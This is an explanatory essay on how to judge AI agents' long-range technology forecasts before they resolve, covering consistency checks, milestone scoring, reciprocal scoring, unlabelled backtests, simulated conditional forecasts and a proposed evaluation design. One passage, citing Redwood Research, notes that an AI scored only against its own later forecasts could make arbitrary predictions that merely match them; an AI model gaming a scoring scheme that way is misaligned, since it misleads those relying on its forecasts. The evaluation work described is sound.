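The forecast about colds depends on both kinds of progress. Suppose FutureSearch's agent assigned a 20% chance to AI greatly speeding up medicine by 2040, with a 25% chance of success if it did and 2.5% if it did not. The total would be 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 7%. If the chance of such a speed-up were really 50%, the total would be about 14%. The hydrogen record is a reason to lower the 25%, because a vaccine that AI designed quickly would still have to pass trials, and healthy people would have to agree to take it.

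## Judging a forecast for 2040 before 2040

Nobody can score FutureSearch's 7% forecast about colds until 2040, and even then one outcome will tell us very little. If events that an agent gives a 7% chance really happen 14% of the time, detecting the error reliably would take about 130 such forecasts, each of which would take 14 years to resolve. There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast very unlikely events well. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, and nobody had tested whether the same selection and training would help with much rarer events.

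Before 2040, researchers can check whether an agent's forecasts are consistent, score the agent on earlier milestones, compare it with other forecasters, or test it on old questions. None of these methods directly measures the accuracy of a 2040 forecast.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. If an agent gives them 50% and 60%, a trader could sell it contracts on both for a total of $1.10 and pay out only $1, whatever happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure. They calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts under the rules of a standard type of market. For forecasts p and q of an event and its opposite, the profit is

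−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p + q = 1 and about 0.01 when p is 50% and q is 60%. The researchers counted a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of the pairs made from questions on forecasting platforms.

The team used ten checks of this kind. More consistent models generally had better (lower) Brier scores, but some checks predicted accuracy much better than others. The best one tested whether the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. Failures on this check correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news reports. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that failed more tended to be more accurate. A model that answered 50% to everything would also pass the check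 on opposites.

FutureSearch reports that leading agents now rarely fail such simple checks, so it looks for forecasts that are logically possible but make no sense together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. Together, these forecasts imply that if Russia does invade another European country, there is a 7 in 8 chance that it will invade Austria. A reviewing model finds such combinations and adjusts the forecasts, and agents whose forecasts need less adjustment are rated as more consistent.

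FutureSearch applied this to nine agents and 1,430 resolved yes-or-no questions. The most consistent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed changes averaging 0.96 percentage points per question and was also the most accurate. The least consistent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed changes averaging 2.04 points and was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, but with only nine agents, the true figure could be from about 0.4 to 0.97.

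The adjusted forecasts were also more accurate for all nine agents, significantly so for four. Paleka and colleagues had corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts using only the rules of probability. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but not reliably more accurate. FutureSearch's adjustments may have worked better because its reviewer also uses judgment. Logic alone cannot show whether the 8% or the 7% is wrong, but the reviewer can take into account that Austria is an unlikely target. FutureSearch's measure is therefore partly a comparison with a second forecaster's opinions, which may explain some of its correlation with accuracy. Repeating the analysis with several reviewing models would show how much of the correlation this explains.

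All these questions resolved within weeks or months. FutureSearch argues that the method should also work over 30 years, because it does not need outcomes. It acknowledges that an agent could be consistent and wrong, but thinks this is unlikely because many individually reasonable forecasts would have to be wrong in the same direction. Yet the superforecasters' AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament were wrong in this way. An agent that predicts slow AI progress on every question would easily pass a consistency check.

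### The same question with other deadlines

A user can run one consistency check without special software, by asking for the same forecast with different deadlines. Suppose the chance that colds will halve for the first time is the same every year. If it totals 7% over the 14 years from 2026 to 2040, the chance within t years is

1 − 0.93^(t/14)

If the yearly chance is constant, a 7% chance by 2040 implies about 2% by 2030 and 16% by 2060. But a yearly chance that changes over time could also give 7% by 2040.

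| Yearly chance | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 2% | 7% | 16% |
| None before 2033, then the same every year | 0% | 7% | 24% |
| The same every year until 2040, then none | 2% | 7% | 7% |

The second pattern fits the agent's reasons best, since it expected no commercial products for at least five to seven years. The third would make sense if progress depended on one project that would close in 2040. An agent that departs from 2% and 16% is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it should be able to explain why. An answer of 5% for 2030 would be hard to defend, because it would leave only two percentage points for the decade when the products are supposed to arrive.

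This check is more informative if the user asks about each deadline in a separate session, because an agent that sees them together can easily make its probabilities consistent. It also needs several runs per deadline, since answers that vary by two points between runs can hide the difference between 0% and 2%. The question must be whether colds will have halved at any time before the deadline, because the probability that the rate will be halved in a particular year can correctly fall as that year moves later. The check is uninformative for systems like Mantic's, which calculate the probabilities for every deadline from the same scenarios.

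### Milestones along the way

A long-range forecast usually depends on earlier events, and people can score forecasts of those events sooner. For colds, one such event might be the start, by the end of 2030, of a phase 3 trial of a nasal spray that prevents infection by many different viruses. Suppose the agent gives this a 30% chance, and gives colds a 20% chance of halving by 2040 if the trial starts and a 1.4% chance if it does not. The overall chance that colds halve is then 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.014, or about 7%.

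In 2031, researchers could score the 30% forecast and check whether the agent had moved its forecast for 2040 to about 20% or 1.4%, but they still would not know whether those two figures were right. Even a good milestone removes little of the uncertainty. If all the agent's figures are correct, learning whether the trial has started improves the expected Brier score of the 2040 forecast from 0.065 to 0.058.

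A useful milestone would change the long forecast a lot whichever way it turned out. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for finding such milestones, and tested it in interviews with 24 people about risks from advanced AI. Milestones chosen for being easy to score can be misleading, because an agent might predict laboratory results very well but predict poorly whether healthy people would use a nasal spray every day.

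In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions did not show whose long-range view was better, which is a reason not to rely on milestones alone.

### Scoring against other forecasters

Researchers can also score forecasters on how well they predict other skilled forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest estimate.

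The researchers tested the incentive on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast in early June 2021 what ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, would be on 30 June. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes did not depend on its forecasts. The table gives the median error relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations. Lower is better.

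| Prize for | Error of central forecasts | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Neither | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcome, but for full ranges it worked slightly less well (p = 0.03). This shows the incentive makes people try harder on questions a few weeks ahead, but not that the panel would be right about 2040. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), notes that this study only demonstrates how to use the method, because nobody can observe the true effects.

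The method's main weakness is that it rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. Someone who exactly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold would have had a perfect reciprocal score, even though AI later won gold.

The method can also penalize useful research. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds an important article in a language that few others read. If the other group is unlikely to find it, the forecaster does better by ignoring it. They suggest using teams large enough that someone on each side will probably find the same information. This problem could be serious for AI agents, because one of their strengths is finding obscure documents in many languages. Agents built on the same model may also agree because they share its tendencies, so a panel judging them should consist of people or of agents built on very different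 models.

A variation is to score today's forecast for 2040 against the forecast that the same agent, or a better one, makes in 2030. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* warns that a chain of such scores must end with a real outcome. Otherwise an AI could make arbitrary predictions, as long as they matched its later ones.

### Old questions about technology

A ten-year backtest would have to start in 2016, so most of the answers would already be in current models' training data. FutureSearch concludes that measuring a leading model's accuracy on ten-year forecasts requires waiting ten years.

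Removing the names and dates can reduce this problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gave about 30 models only unlabelled numbers from the past and asked them to forecast how each series would continue. The series included COVID-19 cases, US house prices up to the end of 2005 and prices during hyperinflations.

More capable models made worse forecasts of house prices three years ahead, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between general ability and accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that more capable models recognised accelerating growth and projected it further, so they made larger errors when the growth stopped. On artificial series that grew in a straight line before a crash, the more capable models were more accurate.

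Sometimes a model considered the right possibility and dismissed it. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still extrapolated the trend. Its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. An agent could make the same mistake about technologies, since many grow quickly and then level off.

Removing the labels prevents a model from recalling the outcome, but also from using knowledge that a real forecaster would use. When the researchers told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, the better models became more accurate than the others. They may have understood epidemics better or remembered what happened.

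### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A funder often needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a new vaccine by 2035 if a project receives a grant. FutureSearch sells such forecasts. Its documentation gives the example of a foundation that asks how many parliamentarians will have signed a campaign statement by the end of 2028 if it gives the campaign group ControlAI nothing, $250,000 or $1 million. At most one of these three forecasts can be scored, because the foundation can choose only one amount.

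The wording can also mislead. Funders tend to choose promising projects, so a grant suggests that a project's science looked good. The chance of success if it is funded may therefore be high even if the money makes no difference. The funder needs a causal forecast, which compares the same project with and without the grant. Alexander suggests an agent could get closer to one by holding many other factors, such as the state of the science, fixed and changing only the funding decision. One company already tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

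Some AI systems did badly on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test in about late 2025. Alexander suspects that they did not fully understand the concept of a conditional question. The institute has since turned to simulated worlds, where researchers can replay the same situation many times and change one thing.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and played 1,000 different continuations of each. If an event occurred in 300 of the 1,000, its true probability was about 30%, so they could compare a forecast with that probability instead of a single outcome.

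The 24 models first made a forecast from a written report on the game. They then learned one fact about what happened next and made a new forecast. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But the size of the change was often wrong, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

The models did better at predicting the effect of a vaccination campaign in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models in that comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, though, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information.

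These results probably underestimate what a deep-research agent can do, because the models could not search and mostly ran with as little reasoning as possible. They suggest that a funder should trust an agent more when it forecasts that a grant would help than when it forecasts by how much, such as a rise from 5% to 9%. A funder could also test this by choosing among similar applicants by lottery. The funded projects would then be no more promising than the others, so comparing the agent's forecasts for each group with that group's outcomes would be a fair test.

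Forecasts in the simulations also got worse the further ahead they looked. In an earlier version of the test, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked about events from 30 to 210 turns ahead. The average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose only from 0.205 to 0.264, while the error on quantities became 4.8 times as large. In the later version, ranges that should have contained 90% of the outcomes contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. A long-range test with only yes-or-no questions could miss much of this decline.

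The direction of the error is less clear. Merrill and colleagues found that better models projected growth too readily in old measles data, but the later study found that most forecasts for the same data were too low. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes were above a level that only 25% should have exceeded. Both findings could be correct if most forecasts were too low and a few were far too high, because a few huge errors can dominate an average.

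### A proposed test of deep-research products

No published study seems to have tested deep-research products on technology timelines using repeated runs, human forecasts and a check of the products' citations. The design proposed below would do so.

The organisers choose 450 separate developments, such as the approval of a drug, the price of a battery or the first power from a new reactor. They ask whether each will happen within six months, one year and two years, and by 2030, 2035 and 2040. Fixed deadlines avoid the bias of studying only events that have already happened. The organisers publish the questions and scoring rules in advance, and include at most 100 questions about AI at each deadline, because one surprise could affect all of them.

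Software could write most of the questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* describes a system that produced 14,073 candidate questions and kept 1,499. About 4% of those would still need to be cancelled as unclear, and the system decided four outcomes wrongly in a sample of 100. If 4% of recorded outcomes were wrong, events that happen 97% of the time would seem to happen only 93% of the time, so people should check every outcome.

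The first three deadlines provide 1,350 questions, but answers about the same development are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the questions give about as much information as 1,350/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 675 independent ones. Ten questions about each of 135 developments would give only as much as about 245.

Each product answers every question in a new session and must give a probability. It answers 50 of the questions ten times each, which shows how much its forecasts vary. It also gives 90% ranges for 120 quantities, such as prices and sales, that will become known within two years.

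For comparison, ten experienced forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. The organisers record any market price at the time of each forecast. They also score two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the trend, because these rules beat most individuals in the 2022 tournament.

Reviewers check the citation for one randomly chosen claim from each of 330 reports per product. They see the claim and the cited page, but not the product's name or its forecast, and record whether the page supports the claim. A separate group judges whether the claim matters to the forecast.

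The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting each fault or difference at the usual 5% significance level. The first row assumes a typical mix of likely and unlikely events.

| Possible finding | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts are five points too high or too low on average | 470 independent questions |
| Events given 70% happen 60% of the time | 170 independent forecasts near 70% |
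| The agent is two points ahead of or behind people on Metaculus's scale | 650 independent questions |
| The agent adds 0.01 nats to the market price | 390 independent questions with a live price |
| The 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time | 85 quantities |
| Cited pages support 75% of one product's claims and 65% of another's | 330 claims from each |

The market comparison may be impossible in a single round because few technology questions have an active market. The human forecasts would be the most expensive part. Asking people about only 70 of the developments would cost less and would be enough to detect a five-point lead, but not a two-point one. Google's standard agent costs $1 to $3 per task, so it could answer everything for about $3,300 to $10,000.

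The first useful results would arrive after six months and the last short-range results after two years. If calibration was clearly worse at two years than at six months, users would have good reason to distrust the same product's forecasts for 2040. If it stayed the same, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the 2040 forecasts have a 14-year horizon, seven times as long. The products will also have changed by then, so the organisers would need to give each new version a fresh set of questions.
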